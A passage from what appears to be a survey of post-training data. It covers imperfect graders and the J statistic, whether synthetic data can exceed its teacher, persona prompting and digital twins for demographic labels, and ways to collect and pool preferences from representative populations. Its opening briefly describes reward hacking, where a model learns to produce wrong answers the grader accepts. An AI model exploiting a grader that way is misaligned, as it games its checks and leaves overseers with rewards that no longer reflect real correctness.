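Let J be the share of correct answers a grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is above zero, the model improves, and grading errors only slow it down. If J is below zero, training makes wrong answers more common. A grader that accepts 70 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.3, so the model still improves. In an experiment that added errors to the grading of Python problems, learning reversed at about J = 0. J can also fall during training, because a model that finds a kind of wrong answer the grader accepts will produce more of it,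 which raises the share of wrong answers accepted.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured more closely how much grading errors hurt performance. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems with three tests each, then scored it on 90 others, roughly by the share of tests its programs passed.

| Source of the reward | Best score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 |
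| Running the tests | 0.900 |
| Tests, with all results for a problem reversed 10% of the time | 0.891 |
| Tests, with all results for a single answer reversed 10% of the time | 0.864 |
| 30-billion-parameter model judge predicting the test results | 0.871 |
| 4-billion-parameter model judge predicting the test results | 0.704 |

Reversing all the results for a problem 30 per cent of the time lowered the score by only about two points, and serious damage began only at 40 per cent. However, Plesner and colleagues drew these errors at random each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel out. Real judges also have biases, which Yi and colleagues show a model will learn. A developer therefore can't judge from the error rate alone whether a verifier is good enough. To find its biases, the developer needs some answers whose correctness is known independently of the verifier.

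### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

Mercor, which supplies human data, says that synthetic data alone is generally thought unable to take a model beyond the current frontier. The model that generates the data still makes mistakes, and the model trained on it picks up its biases and quirks. On this view, synthetic data helps weaker models catch up, but new abilities have to come from people. Mercor and other human-data vendors make money when developers believe this, so their endorsement is weak evidence for it.

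The reasoning is mostly sound for plain imitation. A model that copies unfiltered answers learns to reproduce its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. But this is equally true when the teacher is human, so if imitation were the only way to learn, human data could not take a model beyond the people who wrote it.

Filtering weakens the argument, because a teacher's best answers are better than its typical ones. Feng and colleagues trained a small teacher model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that summarize how a matrix stretches space. Its first answer was accurate to within 1 per cent on 20 per cent of problems. On 60 per cent of problems, at least one of 50 candidate answers was that accurate, but the model's own confidence did not help identify it. When a perfect verifier selected the accurate answers, a new model trained on them was nearly twice as accurate as its teacher. Without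 the verifier, training on even 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the teacher had learned from, produced a worse model.

The general argument fails because models can learn from verifiable rewards without a teacher. Qwen3 8B nearly doubled its score by attempting problems and running tests on its answers, and even using a judge half its size raised the score considerably. The AI systems that produced the machine-checked proofs of 2026 had no teacher for those results either.

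A weaker version of the ceiling remains. Rad and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can only increase the frequency of outputs a model already sometimes produces. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per round, more than 99.9 per cent of rounds contain no success to reward. Practice on easier problems may eventually enable the model to solve the hard one. Otherwise it needs a solution or a useful hint from a person or a stronger model, and for the best model in a field there may be no stronger model.

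### The narrower claim

Human data is not needed everywhere in post-training. A model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output risks collapse, but developers can largely avoid this with stable data, varied teacher models and good filters. These remedies all add information from outside the training loop, and that information doesn't always have to come from people. It can also come from a test suite or a fixed set of stories written by another model.

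The argument that people are needed holds up only where post-training depends on information that neither models nor automatic checks can reliably supply. Lambert similarly says that synthetic data dominates where models are more reliable than people, while people remain essential at capability frontiers, for establishing ground truth and for guiding training.

Some of these roles will last longer than others. At capability frontiers, people are needed because they perform better than models, so the need moves or disappears as models improve. Ground truth is needed mainly to detect errors, so a better model may need fewer trusted labels but still needs some. Guiding training includes deciding what a model should value and whose views count, and people are needed there because they should take part in those decisions.

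## Whether a model can report how a demographic group would judge

Readers agree on whether a sentence contains a date, but they often disagree on whether it is toxic, rude or unsafe. Averaging the labels of whichever annotators are available can therefore hide the views of groups with few members among them. Persona prompting is a possible low-cost remedy, in which a developer asks a model to answer as a member of a described demographic group, such as a Black woman living in America, and collects as many answers as needed.

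Group membership affects some labels much more than others. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that gender, race and politics are linked to judgements of toxicity and hate speech, and that people from a community label gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Demographics explain much less about how people judge whether two words are similar or whether one sentence implies another. Even for offensive language, annotators' moral values matter more than where they live or their cultural background. One study in the survey found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. Naming someone's group therefore leaves out much of what determines their label.

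### Misportrayal and flattening

The strongest case for asking people comes from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They note that web text rarely records who wrote it, so a passage that mentions a blind person may well be by someone who can see. A model prompted to answer as a blind person may therefore repeat what sighted people write about blind people, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal. They also expect flattening, where the model's answers vary less than those of real members of the group, because training rewards a model for producing likely text.

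The researchers tested both predictions with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender. Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers also prompted four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer the same questions as a person of each identity, 100 times per identity. They used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

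One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society today. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. White Americans rarely mention their own race, so much of the text that does mention it may come from others, which may explain the result for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border.

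Flattening was more widespread, with all four models giving less varied answers than people on every question, by nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five answer categories in 100 attempts. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, did not solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers varied in meaning as much as people's. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black men, but a difference remained.

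The evidence of misportrayal is weaker for labels, which matter more for post-training than essays about identity. Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal when the task was to judge whether messages were toxic or to rewrite text more positively, because identity made little difference to the answers. They consider labelling a less harmful use of personas, and sometimes acceptable when hand-labelling would cost too much. But they tested only three messages for toxicity, too few to show that identity rarely matters.

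Wang and colleagues also argue that replacing marginalized people with a model repeats a history of exclusion. Researchers have often simulated disabled people instead of involving them, for example by blindfolding sighted participants. Wang and colleagues argue that this concern would remain even if models overcame the technical problems.

### Estimating a group's average

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, reply that developers often want something simpler than a realistic imitation of a person. To label a comment, a developer may only need to know what share of women would call it toxic. One woman's label is a noisy estimate of that share, and a model's answer to "What percentage of women would find this comment toxic?" is another. The developer should prefer whichever has the smaller error.

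Amin and colleagues measure this with the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true share. Suppose k estimates each have the same bias and a variance V, and the errors of any two have a correlation γ. The variance of their average contains k variance terms of size V and k(k − 1) covariance terms of size γV, all divided by k². Adding the squared bias gives

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

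Only the last term shrinks as the developer collects more estimates. The middle term comes from mistakes the estimates share, and it sets a floor on the total. For example, if ten people from the same town guess what the whole country thinks, adding an eleventh person from that town will not correct the mistakes they share.

Suppose that half of a group calls a comment toxic. The label of a randomly chosen member is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it has no bias and a variance of 0.25. The average of k independently chosen members' labels has a mean squared error of 0.25/k. A model with a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 has an error of 0.2² + 0.01 = 0.05, the same as the average of five human labels. With a bias of 0.35, the model's error is 0.35² + 0.01 = 0.1325, slightly worse than the 0.125 for two human labels.

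Averaging many runs of the first model would remove at most the 0.01, leaving an error of 0.04, equivalent to about six human labels. The model also loses much of its advantage when the group mostly agrees. If 90 per cent of members call the comment toxic, one label has an error of only 0.09, so two labels are enough to beat the model's 0.05.

Amin and colleagues tested real models on 120 online comments, each labelled by at least 50 American crowdworkers from the group in question. They treated the average of these labels as the true share of the group that would apply the label. Other people, and several models, then guessed this share without seeing any of the labels. A single GPT estimate of how women, men or non-binary people would judge had a lower error than a single person's guess. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.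 People were especially poor at guessing about groups other than their own, and error increased greatly when women guessed about men.

This is good evidence that a model can replace a small panel when the goal is to estimate a large group's average judgement of one comment. It is weaker evidence for labelling a whole dataset, because averaging across comments reduces independent human errors but not a consistent model bias. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average share of the group making a given judgement across 1,000 comments that each divide the group evenly. With one human label per comment, the expected squared error is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. A model whose estimate is 0.2 too high on every comment still has a squared error of 0.04.

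The bias also depends on seemingly harmless choices about how to prompt the model. When Amin and colleagues added definitions and examples to the prompt, the model's bias shifted and sometimes changed sign. Letting models reason before answering often made their estimates worse, particularly for non-binary people. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models tended to stop estimating how many people would object and instead decide whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. A developer would need labels from the group to know which prompt to trust.

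### When a persona makes the match worse

A model can be asked what percentage of women would object, or it can be asked to answer as a woman. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested the second approach with 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails on a five-point scale. For each text, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five ratings with the ratings that people in the demographic group chose.

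They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one spread of ratings into another. If Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of the two spreads at or below point k, then

distance = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

score = 1 − distance/4

A perfect match scores 1, and two spreads at opposite ends of the scale score 0. One comment in the data, about politicians telling women what to do with their bodies, shows why the spread matters. Of four men, two rated it 2 and two rated it 3. Of four women, two rated it 1, one rated it 3 and one rated it 5. Both groups average 2.5, so their averages don't show the difference. The running shares at ratings 1 to 4 are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women. The distance is 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 out of a maximum of 4, which gives a score of 0.75.

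Leaving out the persona doesn't make a model neutral. Without one, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. The gap between the scores for White and Black annotators averaged 0.089 for pretrained models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.089 is like shifting more than a third of a model's probability one point on the rating scale further from Black annotators' ratings. The models matched men's and women's ratings about equally well.

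Adding a persona slightly helped the pretrained models for every demographic group. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average effect was close to zero, but personas moved ratings closer to those of White annotators and men, and further from those of Black and Asian annotators and women. The score fell most for offensiveness, by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women.

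For offensiveness, Occhipinti and colleagues also compared how much the persona changed the models' ratings with how much each group's actual ratings differed from the average annotator's. The figures below are rescaled from the five-point scale to a range of 0 to 1.

| Persona | Group's real difference from the average | Change the persona caused in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
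| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The change for the White persona was close to the real difference. The Black persona exaggerated a real difference by about half, and the woman persona produced a difference where almost none existed. Politeness ratings showed no such harm to minority groups, but this was partly luck, because the models had started out rating emails as much less polite than people did, and personas tended to raise ratings whether or not the group itself gave higher ones.

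Each text had only about six ratings, so the spread of ratings within a group could depend on a few people. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons with matched numbers of annotators, and with a measure based only on the most common rating. All the texts were in English, and the pattern may differ in other languages.

These results also suggest that post-training is a more likely cause of flattening than the one Wang and colleagues proposed. Pretraining rewards a model most when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so a perfectly pretrained model would reproduce the full spread of views. On a scale from 0 (all the probability on one rating) to 1 (probability spread evenly across ratings), the pretrained models averaged 0.919 and the instruction-tuned ones 0.274. Amin and colleagues similarly found that post-training cut the variance of models' estimates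 by about a factor of ten, while generally increasing their bias.

The two studies are compatible. Amin and colleagues compared models with small numbers of people, while Occhipinti and colleagues compared each model with and without a persona. A persona could make a model worse at matching Black annotators, but the model's estimate could still be closer to their average than one Black annotator's label is.

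### Testing a model group by group

A developer can check for this problem by testing a model against each group separately. The DICES-350 dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) contains 350 chatbot conversations, each judged for safety by the same 123 people. It includes their age, education, gender and race, so researchers can compare a model's judgments with those of all 123 people or of any group among them.

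Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) used it in *ALTRA-TEST*, which checks whether a model can replace one annotator without lowering agreement too much. The test repeatedly samples items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and measures how much agreement among the three labels changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model passes if the test shows with 95 per cent confidence that disagreement rose by less than a tenth. Human agreement on DICES-350 was 0.20, so disagreement was 0.80, and the model passes only if agreement falls by less than 0.08.

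Four models passed the test when the labels came from the whole pool of annotators: Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemma-3-12B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 overlapping groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6-Luna also failed in two other groups. Gemma-3-12B is much smaller than the leading commercial models, so general ability was a poor guide to which model would pass in every group.

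The failures were narrow and do not show that the three models misrepresent Latinx people in general. The group had 22 annotators, and the more groups a researcher tests, the more likely a model is to fail in at least one by chance. A failure also means only that the test could not rule out an unacceptable loss. A pass means little when people barely agree, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was below that level in 8 of the 13 groups and was lowest among White annotators, at 0.14.

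Their simulations give a clearer reason to test groups separately. The simulated annotators belonged to two groups, each with its own correct labels, in ratios from 9:1 to 5:5. When one group was much larger, a model that followed it usually passed the pooled test, while a model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely did. A developer who relied on the pooled result could therefore reject the only model that represented the minority.

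When Amin and colleagues used DICES to test OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, its estimates of group averages became steadily less accurate as the groups became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. Error was also generally higher for less common racial groups. The researchers had no human guesses to compare with on this dataset, so the test does not show at what point asking people becomes better.

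### Digital twins

If a group label leaves out too much about a person, a developer could use a digital twin, a model that receives a detailed record of one real person and answers new questions as that person. A set of accurate twins would capture both the average view and the range of views in a group. Most research on twins concerns surveys and psychology experiments, not post-training labels, but it provides the best test of whether more personal detail solves the problem.

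Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used a language model to simulate individual people, giving it each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, and compared each person's answers with those of their simulated "twin". The correlation averaged 0.197, compared with 0.145 when the model received only 14 demographic facts about each person, so hundreds of further answers added little.

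The twins' accuracy, measured by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, was 0.748 out of 1. That is only slightly above the 0.746 for a model given only demographic facts and the 0.734 for one given no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. Accuracy and correlation can change independently. Suppose two people rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that answers 3 for both and twins that answer 3 and 5 are both off by one point each time, but only the twins' answers show which person gave the higher rating.

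The twins had the same problems as simpler personas. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers the model gave with only demographic facts than to those of the real people. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar overall results, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.232.

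The twins did better at estimating averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by about 0.35 of the standard deviation in human answers, which is about the error expected from a random sample of eight people. Peng and colleagues round this up to ten. The toxicity study found a similar figure, with one model estimate replacing three to five labels. The twins' errors were mostly biases, so creating thousands more twins would not make their average much more accurate.

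*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, by Zhang and Ma (2026), found much the same with six models, some of them newer. Twins were about 68 to 72 per cent accurate across 17 tasks, but on most individual questions the correlation between people and their twins was below 0.30, and for about half the tasks it was no better than chance. Correlations looked much stronger when the researchers compared a person's answers across several questions, but this is an easier test. Some questions get high ratings from almost everyone, and a twin can reproduce that pattern without any information about the individual. The twins were also more rational than people. In one vaccine scenario, where about 45 per cent of people typically refuse the vaccine, five of the models refused it 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of the time.

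Even a weak correlation might be useful if it let researchers recruit fewer people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examines this using a method that combines human answers with twins' predictions and corrects for the predictions' average error. Because this correction removes a constant bias, the benefit depends on how well the predictions distinguish people who answer higher from those who answer lower in the same experimental condition. If ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' predictions within a condition, the predictions can reduce the variance of the result by a fraction of at most about ρ².

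Across 12 comparisons from classic psychology experiments, the median ρ was 0.028, much lower than the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found. The difference arose partly because the experiments and the model were different, and partly because their figure included differences between versions of a question. In an experiment on how wording affects choices, the twins came close to reproducing the human effect, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for humans. But the correlation within each condition was only 0.003, so the twins did not capture who was more inclined to choose which option.

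If a study falls 10 per cent short of its planned number of participants, the twins can make up the difference only if ρ² exceeds 0.10, which requires a correlation of about 0.32. The highest correlation in the 12 comparisons was 0.26. At the studies' original sizes, the twins did not make up the shortfall in any of 500 repeated draws for any comparison. In a more favourable test, Democrats and Republicans said what they thought of each other, and a twin's political party should help to predict the answer. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation in this test, at 0.222, and the largest reduction in variance was 6.9 per cent.

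The newer models in that test matched average human views better than older ones from the same companies, but were not always better at predicting individuals. In the GPT family, the average gap from the human result fell from 44.8 to 23.3 points, while the individual-level correlation rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. In the Qwen family, the gap also narrowed, but the correlation slipped from 0.195 to 0.187. Models may therefore keep getting better at matching averages without becoming good substitutes for individual people.

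### Averages, ranges of views and rare groups

Most of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what the labels are for. A model can be as good as a few members of a common demographic group at giving a single number for how that group judges a comment. But current models are poor substitutes for people when a developer needs the range of views within the group or the views of particular people.

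A model that gives nearly the same answer every time estimates the average more reliably because its answers have low variance, but a hundred of its answers do not show the range that a hundred people would give. This conflict appears in a stricter version of the test by Omar and colleagues, which fails models that make agreement much higher as well as those that make it much lower. In simulations where the model was a more accurate annotator than people, 98 per cent of models passed the original test, but only 3 per cent passed the stricter version with the same margin.

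Adding variety afterwards does not recover the missing views. When Zhang and Ma adjusted twins' personality answers to match the overall distribution of people's answers, the correlations on individual questions fell, so the adjusted answers were worse at showing which people held which views.

Some training methods would discard the range of judgments anyway. A standard reward model, for example, treats an even split between two firm camps as a tie. For these methods, a good estimate of the average may be all a developer can use. The developer still has to decide whose average to use. Leaving that choice to the model favours White and college-educated annotators, because the models' judgments are closer to theirs by default.

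Small groups remain difficult for models even when a developer needs only the group's average judgement. Amin and colleagues tested whether models and people could tell which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. People were significantly better at this than most of the models, even though a single GPT estimate had been more accurate than a single person's guess at predicting non-binary people's overall judgement. A model can predict the overall judgement well by identifying the comments that almost everyone finds toxic, while missing what distinguishes the group. Small groups are also the hardest to recruit, so developers will be most tempted to use a model for them, even though models are less reliable for these groups than for any others.

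Researchers needed human labels to discover each of these failures. Amin and colleagues could measure bias because at least 50 members of a group had labelled each comment, and 123 people supplied about 43,000 judgements for DICES-350. A routine check can be much smaller. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items with three human labels each are often enough for their test, or roughly 300 labels for each group. The developer still has to recruit members of the group to provide those labels.

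## Collecting preferences from a representative population

Preference data collected from people can still fail to represent the population. A developer may recruit a narrow group, or show a broad group answers too similar to reveal how its members differ. Even when the data records disagreement, combining everyone's choices into one score can hide it.

### Who labels the data

OpenAI's early projects relied on small groups of labellers. The 21 who answered a voluntary survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were disproportionately White and American. The paper recommended that as models take on tasks where people might disagree, the labellers should include members of the groups a model will affect.

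The roughly 40 contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT were a narrow group. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers on a trial task, which tends to exclude people who see things differently. The researchers also wrote the labeling instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom had joined through a waitlist that began with the company's employees.

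Even the labellers OpenAI selected agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by one person, so the data rarely showed where people disagreed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) acknowledges these limits. It does not claim that OpenAI chose the right people, and it suggests that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgements of labellers from that group should perhaps count for more.

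Much less is public about the annotators behind the models of 2025 and 2026. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) found that most or all developers disclosed little about data labour in two successive editions of the index. In the next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, although the index had also added new indicators. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a leading model's annotators are any more representative than InstructGPT's were. The best public evidence on collecting preferences from a broader population comes from two research datasets, PRISM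 and Community Alignment.

### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They matched samples of about 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies so that the countries with the most Prolific users would not dominate. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

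Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a language model. They then held about six conversations each: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted participants' own views. This produced 68,371 rated answers, each linked to an anonymous profile.

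In the opening survey, people largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more about whether a model should reflect their values; those ratings averaged 54 and were spread across the whole scale.

People preferred different models depending on who they were and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among Africans. In samples of only 100 people, chance strongly affected which model came first.

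Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the American sample, took the model each group rated highest, and checked how well it suited the others. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less, and groups of men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 White people chose slightly better models for the population on average than representative groups of 100, but their choices left non-White participants worse off.

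No choice of panel could have satisfied everyone. When the most popular model appeared beside three others, Americans picked it 45 per cent of the time, well above the 25 per cent expected by chance but still less than half.

### Answers too alike to reveal differences

A broad panel can only choose among the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, the data contains nothing about this preference, whoever the annotators are.

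To find out how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four answers. The researchers chose three of the answers to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between. The fourth was a model's ordinary answer. They used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to an emphasis on personal autonomy ("self-expression").

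People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 per cent of the human participants. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. Raising the temperature didn't reliably widen the range of values, because more varied wording can still express the same ones.

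In a set of four answers sampled independently from one model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average. If a model gives such an answer with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in four attempts is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

so 15 per cent corresponds to a p of about 0.04. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 answers per prompt to have a 60 per cent chance of including a traditional one, and nobody can carefully compare 23 answers.

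To address this, the researchers had the model write all four answers together, instructing it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent. The models could already write these answers but rarely did so by default.

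Varied answers also made the data more useful for training. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o label which answer better fitted a chosen value. They then trained models on the labels and had GPT-4o judge whether the new answers fitted that value better than the original models' answers. When the training answers were sampled independently, the fine-tuned models won only about half of the time, no better than chance, even when those answers came from 21 different models. When a single model wrote the training answers together, the fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Because GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but not that people would like the trained models better.

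The Community Alignment dataset applies this method to human choices. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and about two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. These annotators are separate from the YouGov participants and less representative, though the dataset includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or region. For the first message of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary one.

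The method still depends on a model for the differences it shows. Even with the new instruction, 40 per cent of the sets had no traditional answer, and a view the model was never exposed to cannot appear in any set. People can partly compensate by writing their own prompts and explanations. Community Alignment's annotators explained 44 per cent of their choices.

### What pooling does to a divided group

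Suppose a developer has recruited well and shown people two clearly different answers, X and Y. Seventy per cent of the population belongs to a group whose members choose X with probability 0.8. The other 30 per cent choose X with probability only 0.1. Pooling all their choices gives

share choosing X = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

A standard reward model turns this share into a gap between the two scores:

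gap = ln(0.59 / 0.41) ≈ 0.36 in favour of X

A model fitted only to the majority's choices would score X above Y by 1.39, and one fitted only to the minority's would score Y above X by 2.20. The minority has the stronger preference, but the pooled score shows only a mild preference for X.

Reinforcement learning then amplifies the mild preference. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best strategy multiplies the starting odds of X over Y by exp(gap/β). If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds become about 38 to 1. The trained model then gives X about 97 per cent of the time, although only 59 per cent of choices favoured it.

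The pooled data also looks the same as data from a population in which everyone chooses X with probability 0.59. The two populations differ in how consistent each person is. If the same person judges two comparisons of this kind, the two choices match 72 per cent of the time in the divided population and 52 per cent in the uniform one. Asking a second person about each comparison would not distinguish the populations, because two people drawn at random would agree 52 per cent of the time in both. To find the groups, a developer therefore has to record who made each choice and collect many choices from each person. The median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment.

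Once the developer knows the groups, it can train a separate reward model for each and give users answers that suit their group. The InstructGPT paper suggested something similar, but warned that a model tuned to one group could still affect everyone else. Separate models work for a condolence message, where the answer affects only the user, but they don't settle whether a model should help someone write an attack on a third person.

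If everyone must share one model, the developer can instead make the outcome as good as possible for whichever group fares worst (maximin). When the model gives X a fraction q of the time, a member of the majority has a probability of 0.2 + 0.6q of getting the answer they would choose, and a member of the minority has a probability of 0.9 − 0.8q. The lower probability is highest when the two are equal, at q = 0.5.

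Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers further options. A reward model is already a social choice rule, though developers seldom describe it as one. Kirk and colleagues ranked models by imagining a person who moves between them according to how often each beats the other, then scoring each model by the share of time the person would spend on it in the long run. With only two options, X would score 0.59, so this rule does not protect the minority either. Multiplying the groups' approval rates does protect the minority. X gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and Y gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so Y wins.

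| Rule | What the model does | Majority gets its choice | Minority gets its choice | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all choices, with a small penalty | Almost always gives X | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Match the pooled split | Gives X 59% of the time | 55% | 43% | 52% |
| Separate reward models | Gives X to the majority, Y to the minority | 80% | 90% | 83% |
| Protect the worst-off group | Gives X half of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
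| Multiply the groups' approval | Always gives Y | 20% | 90% | 41% |

The same data supports all five results. With more labels, the developer could measure the preferences more precisely, but would still have to decide how much the majority should give up for the minority.

### Asking the public to write the rules

People can help decide the principles a model applies, instead of comparing its answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. The survey company didn't track race, and the researchers excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI because such participants had given poor data in trials.

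Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers provided 21 statements to start with, and participants submitted 1,127 more. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training on principles could not fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes. Participants cast 38,252 votes.

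The researchers then sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' approval rates. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If one group made up 80 per cent of participants, a statement with 95 per cent support in that group and 60 per cent in the other would have 88 per cent support overall but fail with a score of 0.57. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups would pass with 0.74.

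*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, since the chosen principles govern the model even when the user rejects them. The objection is reasonable, because the scoring protects only the groups that the sorting finds. A statement could score 0.81 even if a tenth of each group firmly opposed it.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic was using for its Claude models at the time. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do rather than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who tried both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model trained on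 the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model declined to answer.

But the public's model was worse at matching Americans' political opinions, by two to three percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often refused to give an opinion. A model that imitated the average American's opinions would have scored better on this test, but it would not have followed the public's request for impartiality.

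For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge examples rather than write principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. The prompts covered subjects on which reasonable people might disagree. All participants could read English, but they could write in their own language. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave.

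People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement is weaker evidence for the Spec than it appears, because the ranking model had been trained on human preferences and its rankings might have matched people's whatever the Spec contained.

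Two methods turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses, drafted changes and noticed that people wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

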